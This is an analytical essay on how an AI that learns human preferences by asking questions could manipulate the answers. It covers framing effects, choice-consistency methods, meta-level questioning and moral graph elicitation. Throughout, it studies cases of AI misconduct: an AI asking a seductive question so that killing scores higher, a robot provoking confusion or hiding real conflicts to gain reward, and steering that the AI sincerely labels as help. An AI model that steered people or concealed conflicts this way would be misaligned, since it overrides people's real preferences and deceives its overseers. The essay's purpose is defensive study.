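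The filtering experiments do not test Byrnes's proposal, because the judge saw only what the chatbot did and the chatbot was still motivated by approval. They do suggest that if training rewards steering, the AI's description of its own plans may change along with its behaviour, as the therapy chatbot's reasoning did. A threshold for "I'm manipulating this person" offers little protection once the AI classifies the same plan as encouragement. Byrnes's AI would need a motive that later training on people's answers could not change, which is one reason to combine his approach with designs in which the AI gains nothing from steering.

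Another participant in the discussion proposed setting two equally capable AIs against each other. One presents a plan to a human judge, and the other presents the best case against it to a second judge. If the judges end up with very different views, at least one of them has probably been manipulated. The first AI might hide a bribe in its plan, promising the second a reward for staying silent, but the participant thought the bribe would fail if the second AI's only goal was to stop the plan. Disagreement between the judges would be hard to interpret on a morally underdefined question, because two honest presentations could leave them just as far apart.

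Byrnes also had a little hope for graded AIs, provided researchers became much better at reading what happens inside them. An inspector could then look for the motive behind a question instead of waiting for a forbidden phrase. Early evidence was discouraging. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, whose misleading answers had emerged during training. The flaws in their set-up may explain part of this, because a model without the information to tell a right answer from a wrong one would have no concealed knowledge to detect. An inspector would face a similar difficulty with a model that sincerely classifies its steering as help.

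## Ask the same question in many ways and compare the answers

A judge who reads an AI's questions may miss subtle steering, so a designer can also look for it in people's answers. She asks each person the same question in several ways and checks for coherence, meaning that the person's answers agree. If nearly everyone gives the same answer each time, the wording hardly mattered. If the answers conflict, she has to decide what the AI may conclude from them.

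Answers can conflict sharply even when nobody is trying to steer them. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an online essay, describes a survey of Americans in 1950. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% said yes, and 66% then said that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. The essay suggests that most respondents mildly favored both nationalism and press freedom, and that the first question brought one or the other to mind, in which case neither answer was their "real" one.

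### A learner that can explain every answer

Armstrong's "cake or death" case shows how badly an AI can misread such a conflict. The AI is unsure which of the two people want. A dull question gets the answer "cake", and a sufficiently seductive one gets "death". If the AI assumes that people are rational, no simple reward function over cake and death fits both answers. But a function that also takes account of the question fits perfectly:

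| | Cake | Death |
|---|---|---|
| After the dull question | 1 | 0 |
| After the seductive question | 0 | 1 |

According to this function, people want cake in worlds where the AI asked the dull question and death in worlds where it asked the seductive one. The function fits every answer so far and will correctly predict the next ones. If the AI can cause three deaths with the effort it takes to bake one cake, and each cake or death counts for one point, it scores 1 point by asking the dull question and baking, and 3 by asking the seductive question and killing. It therefore asks the seductive question.

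Statisticians call this kind of error overfitting, in which a model fits its data too closely and includes accidents of data collection. More data of the same kind would not correct the AI, because people would keep answering "death" to the seductive question.

The test for rigging can miss this problem too. How people respond to each question is a fact about the world, and if the AI's reward function depends only on that, the learning process is uninfluenceable. The AI doesn't need to shift its goal, because the goal already rewards it for asking the seductive question and then killing.

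Marking the question as one of the AI's own actions and leaving it out of the reward function doesn't help either. The spoken question is still part of the world, as vibrations in the air, and people might in principle prefer death in worlds that contain those vibrations. Armstrong concludes that the AI has to know that people are irrational, recognise this case as an example of irrationality, and find sound principles for deciding how to ask. He and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a preference from an error, so the designer has to supply some of that knowledge.

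### Separating the question from the options

Economists have a similar problem when the order of names on a ballot influences voters, or when shoppers keep whatever option a website selected for them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe each choice by a set of options, $A$, and a frame, $f$, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The person's choice is $c(A, f)$. In Armstrong's case, $A$ contains cake and death both times and only $f$ differs, so the two answers conflict and the AI is not allowed to explain the conflict away.

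Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give a reason for drawing this line. If every feature of a question counted as part of the option, each option would exist in only one situation, and a choice in one situation would offer no guidance about any other. They decide what belongs to the option by considering what stays the same when someone else chooses on the person's behalf. A planner who must give a woman a red car or a green one can ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. The wording of a question is part of her own act of choosing, which doesn't happen when the planner decides for her. An AI that acts on people's behalf is in the planner's position, so it should treat cake and death as the options, without counting "death after a seductive question" as a separate one.

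It is sometimes hard to tell a frame from relevant information. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. The best man depends on who she is, so her identity is relevant information and not a frame. With the imperfect brain emulation, a person may learn about the memory loss from "replacement by someone who has read your diary" but not from "a cure for death". The person's two answers then need not conflict, because the person knew more when giving one of them. Before comparing wordings, a designer has to make sure they convey the same facts.

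*Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects to both frameworks, arguing that frames affect people's welfare even if people cannot control them when they choose. This is plausible for questions about identity. Someone who accepts emulation as a cure may be happier afterwards than someone who accepts it as a replacement, although both get the same procedure.

### Conclusions that hold under every wording

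A reader of the essay on underdefined values repeats a legend that the ancient Sumerians considered each important decision twice, once sober and once drunk, in either order. They carried out only the decisions they accepted both times.

Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, $P^*$, applies the same idea to any number of situations. Let $C(X, d)$ be the options that a person is willing to choose from the set $X$ under the way of asking $d$. Then

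$$x\,P^*\,y \quad \text{if} \quad y \notin C(X, d)$$

for every admitted situation $(X, d)$ in which both $x$ and $y$ are available. In words, $x$ beats $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when she could have had $x$.

$P^*$ has no cycles under two assumptions. The first is that the person chooses something in every admitted situation. The second is that the admitted situations include every finite set of options under at least one way of asking. Suppose that $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $c$ beat $a$. By the second assumption, some admitted situation offers all three. There, $a$ rules out $b$, $b$ rules out $c$, and $c$ rules out $a$, so the person would choose nothing, which contradicts the first assumption.

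Comparisons between pairs don't have this protection, and reward models usually learn from pairs. A person may pick $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, but pick $a$ when all three are available. The pairwise choices alone form a cycle. Using all four choices, $P^*$ ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, but doesn't rank $a$ against $c$.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that $P^*$ ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never overrules a choice. But it doesn't rank a pair when the answers conflict. In "cake or death", the person chooses each option once, so $P^*$ ranks neither above the other. Adding another way of asking can only remove rankings. If an AI were required to respect every unambiguous preference, it could avoid respecting almost any of them by finding one wording that reverses the answer.

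Salant and Rubinstein ask when choices that depend on framing look as though they came from a single preference. In one result, they show that a person's choices fit a single ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, if two conditions hold. First, each frame must bring some complete ranking to her mind. Second, if she chooses $x$ from one set under some frame and from a second set under the same or another frame, she must also choose $x$ from the two sets combined under some frame.

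People can easily fail these conditions. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. He never picks the middle of three options, but he may pick either option when offered any two. No single ranking fits these choices, because never picking the middle option from all three means another option ranks above it, yet he may pick it over either of the others in a pair.

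Even when a single ranking fits a person's choices, it may not describe what she wants. In another of their examples, a person considers only the first few options that catch her attention and picks the best of those. If the number she considers varies, the ranking that fits her choices puts one option above another only when the first is both better and more eye-catching. An AI that adopted this ranking would give as much weight to what catches her eye as to what she prefers.

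### Excluding suspect questions

A designer can get more verdicts by excluding some situations from the comparison. Bernheim and Rangel mention situations that confuse or manipulate people, and propose a narrower test, under which a situation is suspect if the person misunderstands which options she has. She might have overlooked something, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly forecast a consequence. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that her choices elsewhere contradict.

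This test uses evidence other than the choices themselves. Suppose a man chooses $x$ when he hears the options described, and $y$ when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was dark or that he is blind, the choice of $x$ is the better guide to what he wants. Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. When the evidence is weaker, Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally marking a situation as suspect and comparing the results with and without it.

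The test would exclude a question that led the woman to believe most people recover their memories after emulation. But if she fully understands two honest descriptions and still answers them differently, as she may with a morally underdefined question, the test would exclude neither.

A designer might instead keep whatever answer the person gives most often. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with this. Anyone can create more variations of a situation, so an AI could make the answer it wants the most common by asking nine versions of a seductive question and only one of the dull question. People may also decide best in an unusual situation, for example if only one wording in ten explains the memory loss clearly.

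Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping a group of situations in which the choices are coherent and treating the rest as anomalies. But any choice is coherent by itself, so the designer has to say how large the group must be, and they offer no general rule for this.

The essay on underdefined values argues that whether drunken behaviour reveals someone's true values depends partly on whether he wants it to, and he will probably decide that while sober. Choosing which answers to exclude is therefore also a judgment about values.

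### Learning from people who do not switch

In most surveys each person hears a question only once, so nobody can see who would have switched. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what the consistent choosers want, meaning the people who would give the same answer either way. Their method requires four assumptions:

1. The option that a person prefers does not depend on the frame.
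2. Which frame people get is unrelated to how they would answer. Random assignment guarantees this.
3. Someone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Let $Y_0$ be the share of people who choose A when the frame discourages it, and $Y_1$ the share who choose A when the frame encourages it. By the fourth assumption, anyone who chooses A despite discouragement would also choose it with encouragement, so $Y_0$ is the share who always choose A. Likewise, $1 - Y_1$ is the share who always choose B. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is therefore

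$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + 1 - Y_1}$$

Goldin and Reck applied this method to a large American company's pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and 85.9% took part after the company began enrolling people automatically unless they opted out. On these assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either system, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan.

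The same arithmetic works for the 1950 survey if the question order was random and, for each question, any answers it changed all moved in the same direction. On the communist journalists, 36% would have said yes in either order and 27% would have said no in either order, so 63% were consistent, and 57% of those were in favour. On the American journalists, 76% were consistent, and 87% of those were in favour.

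The formula leaves out the people who switch. They may or may not have wanted the pension, so Goldin and Reck can conclude from the four assumptions only that between 49.1% and 85.9% of all employees wanted it. Without the fourth assumption, they can conclude only that at least 35% did. To narrow the range, they assumed that employees who switched wanted the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, which gave 75.0%. A different model, in which people accept the default when little is at stake for them, gave 69.2%. The consistent employees were probably not typical of the company, because groups with more of them also showed a stronger preference for the pension.

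A designer who thinks that people who switch answers have no preference worth counting can count only the consistent choosers. This is a substantial judgment about values, since it would have excluded 37% of Americans on the question about communist journalists. Alternating the wordings and counting every answer also biases the result, by pulling it towards 50%. Suppose 60% of voters are consistent, 80% of those support a proposal, and everyone else follows the wording. If two opposed wordings are used equally often, 68% vote yes, and the proposal misses a three-quarters majority that it would have won among consistent voters alone.

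Sometimes a designer can learn about the people who switch by making them less sensitive to the frame, for instance with a simpler form or less time pressure. In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, 40% of people choose an option under one frame and 65% under another. Under better conditions, the figures are 45% and 50%, so the share who answer consistently rises from 75% to 95%. Of the 20% of people who became consistent, only a quarter prefer the option, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along. The method works only if the better conditions reduce sensitivity to the frame without changing what people want. The forced delay in the experiments on philosophers didn't reduce it.

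The fourth assumption is the riskiest when an AI can tailor its questions. If half of a group would say yes only to one wording and the other half would say yes only to the other wording, the formula counts everyone as consistent, even though everyone would change their answer if the wording changed.

A survey of a given size also gives the designer a less reliable estimate of people's preferences when the wording influences them more strongly, because fewer of them are consistent. By a formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018), a survey that tests each of two wordings on 100 people has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if 40% choose A under one wording and 65% under the other. If the shares are 5% and 95%, only a tenth of people are consistent and the standard error is about 15 points.

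### Five wordings: an invented example

Suppose 100 people answer the same question under five wordings, and 80, 75, 70, 72 and 30 of them choose A. Since everyone answers every wording, the designer can see who changes their answer.

| Wordings counted | Always A | Always B | Switch | A's share of consistent choosers | People who may prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 25 | 15 | 60 | 62.5% | 25 to 85 |
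| First four only | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% | 60 to 85 |

The last column assumes that people who always give the same answer mean it, and that those who switch could prefer either option. With all five wordings, only 40 people answer consistently. A leads among them, but as few as 25 people overall could prefer it. With only the first four wordings, at least 60 people prefer A, which is a majority whatever the others prefer.

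Whether to count the fifth wording depends on why it had such an effect. If it told people that choosing A would leave their children heartbroken, the designer could reasonably exclude it and report 80%. But if A is the brain emulation and only the fifth wording explained the memory loss, she should exclude the other four, which leaves 30 people out of 100 in favour of A.

The answers look the same in both stories, so they can't show which wording to exclude. Whoever makes that decision can turn a minority into a large majority. An AI that decides which wordings count has about as much control over the result as one that words a single question itself. The designer should therefore fix the grounds for exclusion before anyone sees the answers, and report the result with and without any disputed wording.

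### Steering that comparison misses

Comparing wordings helps when an AI has found one especially effective way to steer people's answers. The answers to that wording stand out from the rest, so a person can examine it. If the AI may act only on answers that also hold under wordings that people wrote, one persuasive wording is not enough to give it a goal that is easier to achieve.

The comparison misses any influence that affects every wording equally. If a conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments came before all five questions, A might gain votes under each of them, and people's answers could become more coherent. The comparison would also miss the effect of months of trust-building, or of a fact that all five wordings leave out. Goldin and Reck's third assumption fails in these cases, because people who make the same mistake under every frame count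 as consistent.

Repeating a question can also make a person's answers agree. She may remember her first answer and stick to it, and the choice-blindness experiments showed that people will even defend answers they never gave. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see the frames may affect their choices. A researcher can avoid this by asking each person only one wording, but then learns only about the group. That may be enough for a goal that many people share. When one woman has to decide about her own emulation, the only way to compare wordings is to ask her more than once. Long gaps between the questions would help, if the decision can wait.

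### Coherent answers from an arbitrary start

People's answers can be consistent with one another and still depend on something arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student was asked whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

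Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the lesser one. Each student's prices made sense relative to one another, even though an irrelevant number had influenced how high they were. In another experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise and said whether they would listen to it again for a certain sum. Students who were first asked about 10 cents later wanted about 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

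Bernheim and Rangel model this with two goods, in amounts $y$ and $z$, and an anchor, $d$, such as the number that someone saw first:

$$U(y, z \mid d) = u(y) + d\,v(z)$$

For any fixed $d$, the person is consistent. Suppose option X offers $u = 4$ and $v = 1$, and option Y offers $u = 2$ and $v = 2$. When $d$ is 1, X wins by 5 to 4. When $d$ is 3, Y wins by 8 to 7. Rewording the question will not reveal this reversal if the anchor stays the same, so the designer has to vary the anchor too. $P^*$ then ranks one option above the other only if that option wins at both the lowest and the highest value of $d$.

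An interviewer could easily set such an anchor by accident. If it asks the woman whether she would give up one year of memories for emulation, and then asks for the most she would give up, her second answer may depend on the "one". She may reliably say that losing ten years is worse than losing five, but that doesn't show how many years she would give up. The students' rankings were much more stable than their prices, so a designer should trust answers about which option is better more than answers about how much better it is.

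### Two AIs with opposed goals

A comment on *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* proposes having two opposed AIs argue before separate judges. This also compares two ways of asking the same question, because each AI pushes as hard as it can in its own direction. Under the proposal, sharply different verdicts are a sign of manipulation.

A single pair of judges, however, gives very weak evidence of even a strong effect of the question, because people often disagree anyway. If two randomly chosen Americans in 1950 had been asked about communist and American journalists in opposite orders, they would have disagreed about the communist journalists 56% of the time. If both had heard the same order, they would still have disagreed 46% of the time with the question about communist journalists first, or 39% with the one about American journalists first.

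With many judges, a designer could randomly assign each judge to hear one of the AIs and apply Goldin and Reck's formula. The fourth assumption is fairly plausible here, since one AI argues for the plan and the other against it. Judges who approve after hearing only the case against the plan would presumably have approved either way. But if both AIs are very persuasive, few judges will be consistent, and the estimate will be poor when the danger is greatest. The comparison would also miss anything that both AIs leave out.

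### Coherence inside a language model

If coherence alone were enough to find the right answers, an AI might learn what people mean without asking them much at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They gave a language model examples without labels, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and used an algorithm to search for labels that fit together. The algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, gives a set of labelled examples, $D$, the score

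$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Marking two different answers to the same sum as correct would be a contradiction. Without $I(D)$, the algorithm could make every label predictable by giving all the examples the same label.

The researchers then trained the model on the labels the algorithm had found. It checked maths solutions and recognised common misconceptions about as well as a model trained on correct labels. It outperformed a model trained on paid annotators' labels at judging which of two chatbot replies was better. So for concepts such as truth and helpfulness, the coherent labels roughly matched what the researchers intended.

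The algorithm failed on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, doing no better than chance at finding which poems a person with that preference would choose. Many sets of labels can be coherent, and the method finds one based on a concept that already stands out to the model, such as truth. One person's liking for the sun doesn't stand out in this way. A person's view of how much memory she could lose and still be herself may be just as individual, and an AI that relied on coherence could replace it with a more common view without producing any contradictions.

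## Ask people how they want to be asked

Comparing a person's answers to different wordings of a question can show that they conflict, but it can't resolve the conflict. In Shah's procedure, the AI then asks her how it should ask. If her reply depends on how the AI worded this meta-level question, the AI still influences the choice of wording.

### One case, step by step

Suppose the woman who is considering imperfect brain emulation has read a full account of the memory loss. Before asking for her decision, the AI plans to ask whether she wants to see her grandchildren grow up and whether someone without most of her memories would still be her. The AI can predict that she will accept emulation if it asks about her grandchildren first and refuse if it asks about her memories first. So it asks her which order she wants, what else she would like to know, and whom she would like to consult.

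She replies that she wants to start with the memories, because her grandchildren's future counts in favour of emulation only if she will be there to see it. If she would give this answer however the AI worded the meta-level question, the AI can ask the questions in the order she chose and act on her refusal. To find out, it has to consider more than one wording, such as a plain one ("Which question should come first?") and a leading one that mentions that most people begin with what they hope to gain.

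| After the plain wording | After the leading wording | Is the matter settled? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the memories first, and refuses | She wants the memories first, and refuses | Yes |
| She wants the memories first, and refuses | She wants a week with written material, and refuses | Yes |
| She wants the memories first, and refuses | She wants the grandchildren first, and accepts | No |

In the middle row she has no settled view of how the AI should ask, but this makes no difference to her decision. The AI needs to go further only in the bottom row.

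Her reply could also be a rule for handling conflicting answers, such as "ask me both ways, and if I contradict myself, do nothing". This lets her accept the consequences of inaction herself, rather than have a designer accept them for her by making inaction the default.

Choosing advisers needs more care than choosing the order of questions. If the woman's sister opposes emulation and her doctor recommends it, her answer may depend on which of them advises her, just as the child's career depended on which parent it chose. She can choose her adviser herself, but if the AI draws up the list, it regains most of the control it gave away.

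The AI also has to decide whether to tell her which answer each order would lead her to. If it does, choosing an order amounts to answering the original question. If it doesn't, the AI can predict the result of her choice but she can't. Telling her seems better, and Shah's procedure requires true and useful information anyway. She would learn that she has no settled view, which gives her a reason to take more time or seek a different kind of help.

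### Whether higher levels are more stable

If a person's answer about how she wants to be asked depends on how that question is worded, the AI can ask how she wants to choose a method of asking, and so on to higher levels. There is some reason to expect less conflict at those levels, since someone torn about death and memory may still be sure that she wants accurate information, time to think and no pressure.

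The essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives a reason to expect the opposite. Most people have never thought about how they ought to form their moral views, so chance influences should affect their opinions on this question even more than their opinions on ordinary moral questions. The essay offers no measurements, but the order effects on philosophers' general principles also suggest this.

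Suppose that at each level, half of the remaining questions get a settled answer. Three levels then leave 12.5% of questions open, and ten leave about 0.1%. Now suppose the chance of a settled answer halves at each level, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. However many levels the AI goes up, the share of open questions never falls below

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

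The numbers are invented, but going up levels can fail permanently if people's views become less settled quickly enough as the levels rise. People also run out of patience long before the tenth level.

### Knowing when to ask

Armstrong, drawing on his discussions with Gorman, objected that the AI must already know a great deal about people to use such a procedure. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, he sets out what it would have to do:

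- ask when the issue matters to people
- ask in the way that best brings out their genuine preferences
- go up a level when those preferences are ambiguous
- phrase the meta-level questions so that the answers approximate what people's idealised selves would say

All of this is much easier for an AI that already knows people's preferences, including those they would reach on reflection. Armstrong doubts that any other AI could do it. His robot and cat example concerns the first requirement.

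A simple rule for when to ask compares costs. Let $p$ be the chance that acting without asking would go against the person's wishes, $L$ the loss if it does, and $k$ the cost of interrupting her. The AI should ask if

$$p\,L > k$$

In an empty room, both $p$ and $L$ are tiny. Both are higher if there is a cat against the wall. Armstrong rightly objects that only her values can determine the loss $L$ and the burden of asking $k$, but rough estimates may be enough. If $L$ is a thousand times $k$, the AI should ask whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1%. If it underestimates $L$ tenfold, it will ask only when $p$ exceeds 1%. That error wouldn't change whether it asks about most movements around a kitchen, where $p$ is well below 0.1%, or about most decisions on a person's death, where $p$ is well above 1%.

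Armstrong also objected that a rule to go up a level whenever the AI could get any answer it likes would apply to every six-centimetre move. A designer could add the condition that the answer must matter too, but this again requires an estimate of $L$.

Besides the analogy of Alice helping Bob, Shah had a more general reply. He wrote that when people describe a very competent AI that fails because it doesn't understand all of human values, the failure usually seems unlikely, solvable by asking the person, or unimportant. He later added that laws and norms could deal with some cases. One of his two examples of such failures was an AI that injects someone with heroin because it predicts that he will then want more. The other was an AI that is unsure whether someone would rather explore space or stay on Earth, guesses Earth, and takes irreversible steps that keep him there.

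Both examples support Shah, because an AI wouldn't need a detailed theory of values to recognise that it should ask. It would need to know only that people care about injury, addiction and irreversible changes to their lives. The same is true of the cat example, where the robot needs to know only that cats can be hurt and that people mind. But none of this helps if the AI gains by not asking, because it could then set $p$ low enough to avoid asking, just as the simulated agent avoided both parents.

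Byrnes proposed separating the decision to ask from the wording of the question. To keep his AI from being paralysed when no plan seems acceptable, he would let it consult its supervisor, but the part of the AI that holds its motives would not write the question. That part could only press a button that sends people a record of the AI's internal state. They would examine the record with tools for interpreting such systems and, if they approved the plan, edit the AI's motives to permit it. For example, an AI might press the button to seek permission for a plan that would solve global warming but put the world in an unprecedented situation.

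This would remove the AI's control over how questions are worded, but not over when to ask them. Byrnes said he hadn't thought the idea through very much. It depends on whether people can understand the record. It also works better for questions about what the AI may do than for questions about what the woman wants, because somebody still has to explain emulation to her.

### Where to stop

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has proposed that an AI learn from feedback at every level and treat no level as final. The woman could correct the AI's reading of her answer, its way of asking, or its way of learning from corrections, and any of these corrections could itself be mistaken. English usage works in roughly this way, since speakers correct sentences and also dispute the rules in grammar books, and nobody has final authority. Under this proposal, one manipulated answer doesn't fix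 the AI's goal for ever. But the AI still needs some initial way of weighing feedback from different levels, and because people can always revise the process, the AI has something to influence at every level. The proposal also helps little with an irreversible choice such as emulation, where leaving the question open means refusing for now.

Armstrong's June 2019 research agenda aims to combine a person's preferences into a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. It also uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. If the woman wishes she cared less about appearances, that wish can reduce the weight of her preference for looking young. Where her meta-preferences conflict or give no guidance, the result depends on the method the designers chose. This ends the regress, but it lets the designers' choices affect the result. Armstrong accepts this kind of drawback.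 *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that there will be several safe ways to make someone's values precise, and that choosing among them requires a value judgment. A reader suggested there that an AI should simply present the world to people in ways they would approve of. The reply was that deciding how to do this means choosing among human values.

Asking what the woman would want if she knew more and had thought for longer may not avoid such choices. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that idealised versions of a person may disagree, with no neutral way to choose between them. One version of the woman might spend ten years among emulations and come to regard them as people who had survived, while another might spend ten years with people who had lost their memories and come to regard emulation as a kind of death. Both would be well informed and have reflected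 at length, so she would need some other standard to prefer one, and her present standards may not settle the matter. If Carlsmith is right, Armstrong's requirement that meta-level answers should approximate people's idealised selves does not pick out a single set of answers, and more skilful questioning would not change that.

A household robot can use Demski's approach, since its owner can change her mind tomorrow about the cooking. A decision with a deadline needs a stopping rule like the ones in Armstrong's agenda, preferably one the person has seen and accepted in advance. Carlsmith's argument is a reason not to claim that either method discovered what the person wanted all along.

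A person may also want to stop the process herself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked Shah about someone who wants her AI to make her more faithful to a religion or a cause. That meta-level answer could prevent her from ever giving a different one. Shah thought the AI might warn her and then help, because a few people locking in bad values would not be terrible. Dai replied that people gain status by showing loyalty to their group, so a few cases might lead many others to do the same. Shah expected most people to ask for help gaining status without making it impossible to change their minds, partly because the values that win status change over time.

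### Asking which values are wiser

Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute have tried a different way of going up a level, in which people judge whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call the method moral graph elicitation and report a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It worked as follows:

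1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone offered a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan protects, when they had lived by that value themselves, or whom they admired for it.
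3. GPT-4 turned the interview into a "values card", a list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The list left out merely practical concerns, and the participant could edit it.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
5. If most participants agreed, the researchers recorded a link from one value to the other. The links and values together form the moral graph.

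One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it against something else. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, in which a vote from a highly ranked value counts for more. If people judge A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, the support for A also raises C's rank.

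The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 links, and the judgements about which values were wiser formed only one small cycle. On abortion, women with experience of the question most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". It rose to the top as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one value in one scenario.

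About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes this figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person may accept the result as fair and still prefer their own value.

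Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that their method is somewhat resistant to manipulation. They argue that people know what they pay attention to when making a choice only from having made such choices, so a rousing speech can't easily give them a value they have never used. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which places the method in a larger programme for aligning AI and institutions, contrasts it with methods that may collect only blanket statements such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". In the trial, the most ideological reply on abortion said that it would be murder and the girl should do what Jesus wanted. The interview turned this into a card, and the winning value in that part of the graph concerned personal growth anchored in faith. Participants who had begun with slogans were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

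This is evidence about slogans that people bring with them, not about an interviewer who wants a particular answer, because nobody in the trial tried to steer the result. Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants and acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. GPT-4 chose the follow-up questions and wrote the cards and stories, and it was told to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. People's approval of their own cards is also weak reassurance, since respondents in other studies readily accepted inaccurate summaries of their views.

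A designer could test the stories by having the AI write one for each direction, from A to B and from B to A, and randomly assigning each reader one of the two. If most readers of each story say that the person became wiser, they are probably responding to the writing rather than to the change it describes. If only one direction persuades people, the link is more credible. The test wouldn't show whether the AI had written one story better than the other, so people should write some of the stories too. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

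The method also needs a fallback. About 4% of the time, the researchers found no value that reconciled a conflict, and they left the AI without a recommendation. They interpret cycles as a sign that different people may need different models, or that the conflict must be settled another way, such as by voting.

### Averaging and tossing a coin

Shah's last resort is to choose at random among the options or take an average. Averaging gives control to whoever chooses the wordings, even though it sounds fair. Under the five invented wordings, 80, 75, 70, 72 and 30 people out of 100 chose A, which averages to a clear majority of 65.4%. Someone could lower that average by adding more wordings that each produce 30%, perhaps by changing a word or two in the fifth.

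| Extra wordings at 30% | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 72% |
| Two | 55.3% | 70% |
| Four | 49.7% | 30% |
| Five | 47.7% | 30% |

A loses its majority once there are four extra wordings, even though nobody has changed their mind. The median, the middle result when they are ranked, changes less than the average with two extra wordings but falls sharply with four. A designer could count near-identical wordings as one, which would bring the average back to 65.4%, but someone has to decide which wordings are near-identical. It is safer for people to write all the wordings before anyone sees an answer.

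Choosing at random avoids having to pick a wording, but the result depends on how the options are listed. If the household robot chooses at random between cooking and tidying, each has an even chance. If someone splits cooking into lunch and dinner, the robot will cook two times out of three.

Averaging goals instead of answers can produce a very different result from a coin toss. Suppose the robot can earn 10 points by cooking if cooking is its goal, and 1 point by tidying if tidying is its goal. If the two goals are weighted equally, cooking is worth 5 points and tidying half a point, so the robot always cooks, whereas with a coin toss it would tidy half the time.

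Either fallback can also give the robot a reason to cause the conflict that triggers it. The robot can expect 1 point if its owner would settle on tidying, but if her answers conflict, it can expect 5 points from the mixture or 5.5 from the coin toss. It therefore gains by asking confusing questions, even if none of them favours cooking. If the fallback is instead to do nothing, which earns the robot no points, the robot gains by hiding a real conflict and reporting a settled answer. Someone other than the AI should therefore judge whether the person's answers conflict.

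### When a person cannot safely hear the argument

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values and links to a moral graph, with people checking its reasoning. Dai had already argued in 2021 that asking a person how she wants to be informed assumes she can hear arguments without losing her judgement, a difficulty that applies to any such plan.

In Dai's example, a woman's AI receives a message from her friend containing a new moral argument that bears on a decision she is about to make. A hostile AI may have compromised the friend and may now be using him to compromise her. Shah answered that her AI should explain this worry, make sure she understands the consequences, and then do as she decides.

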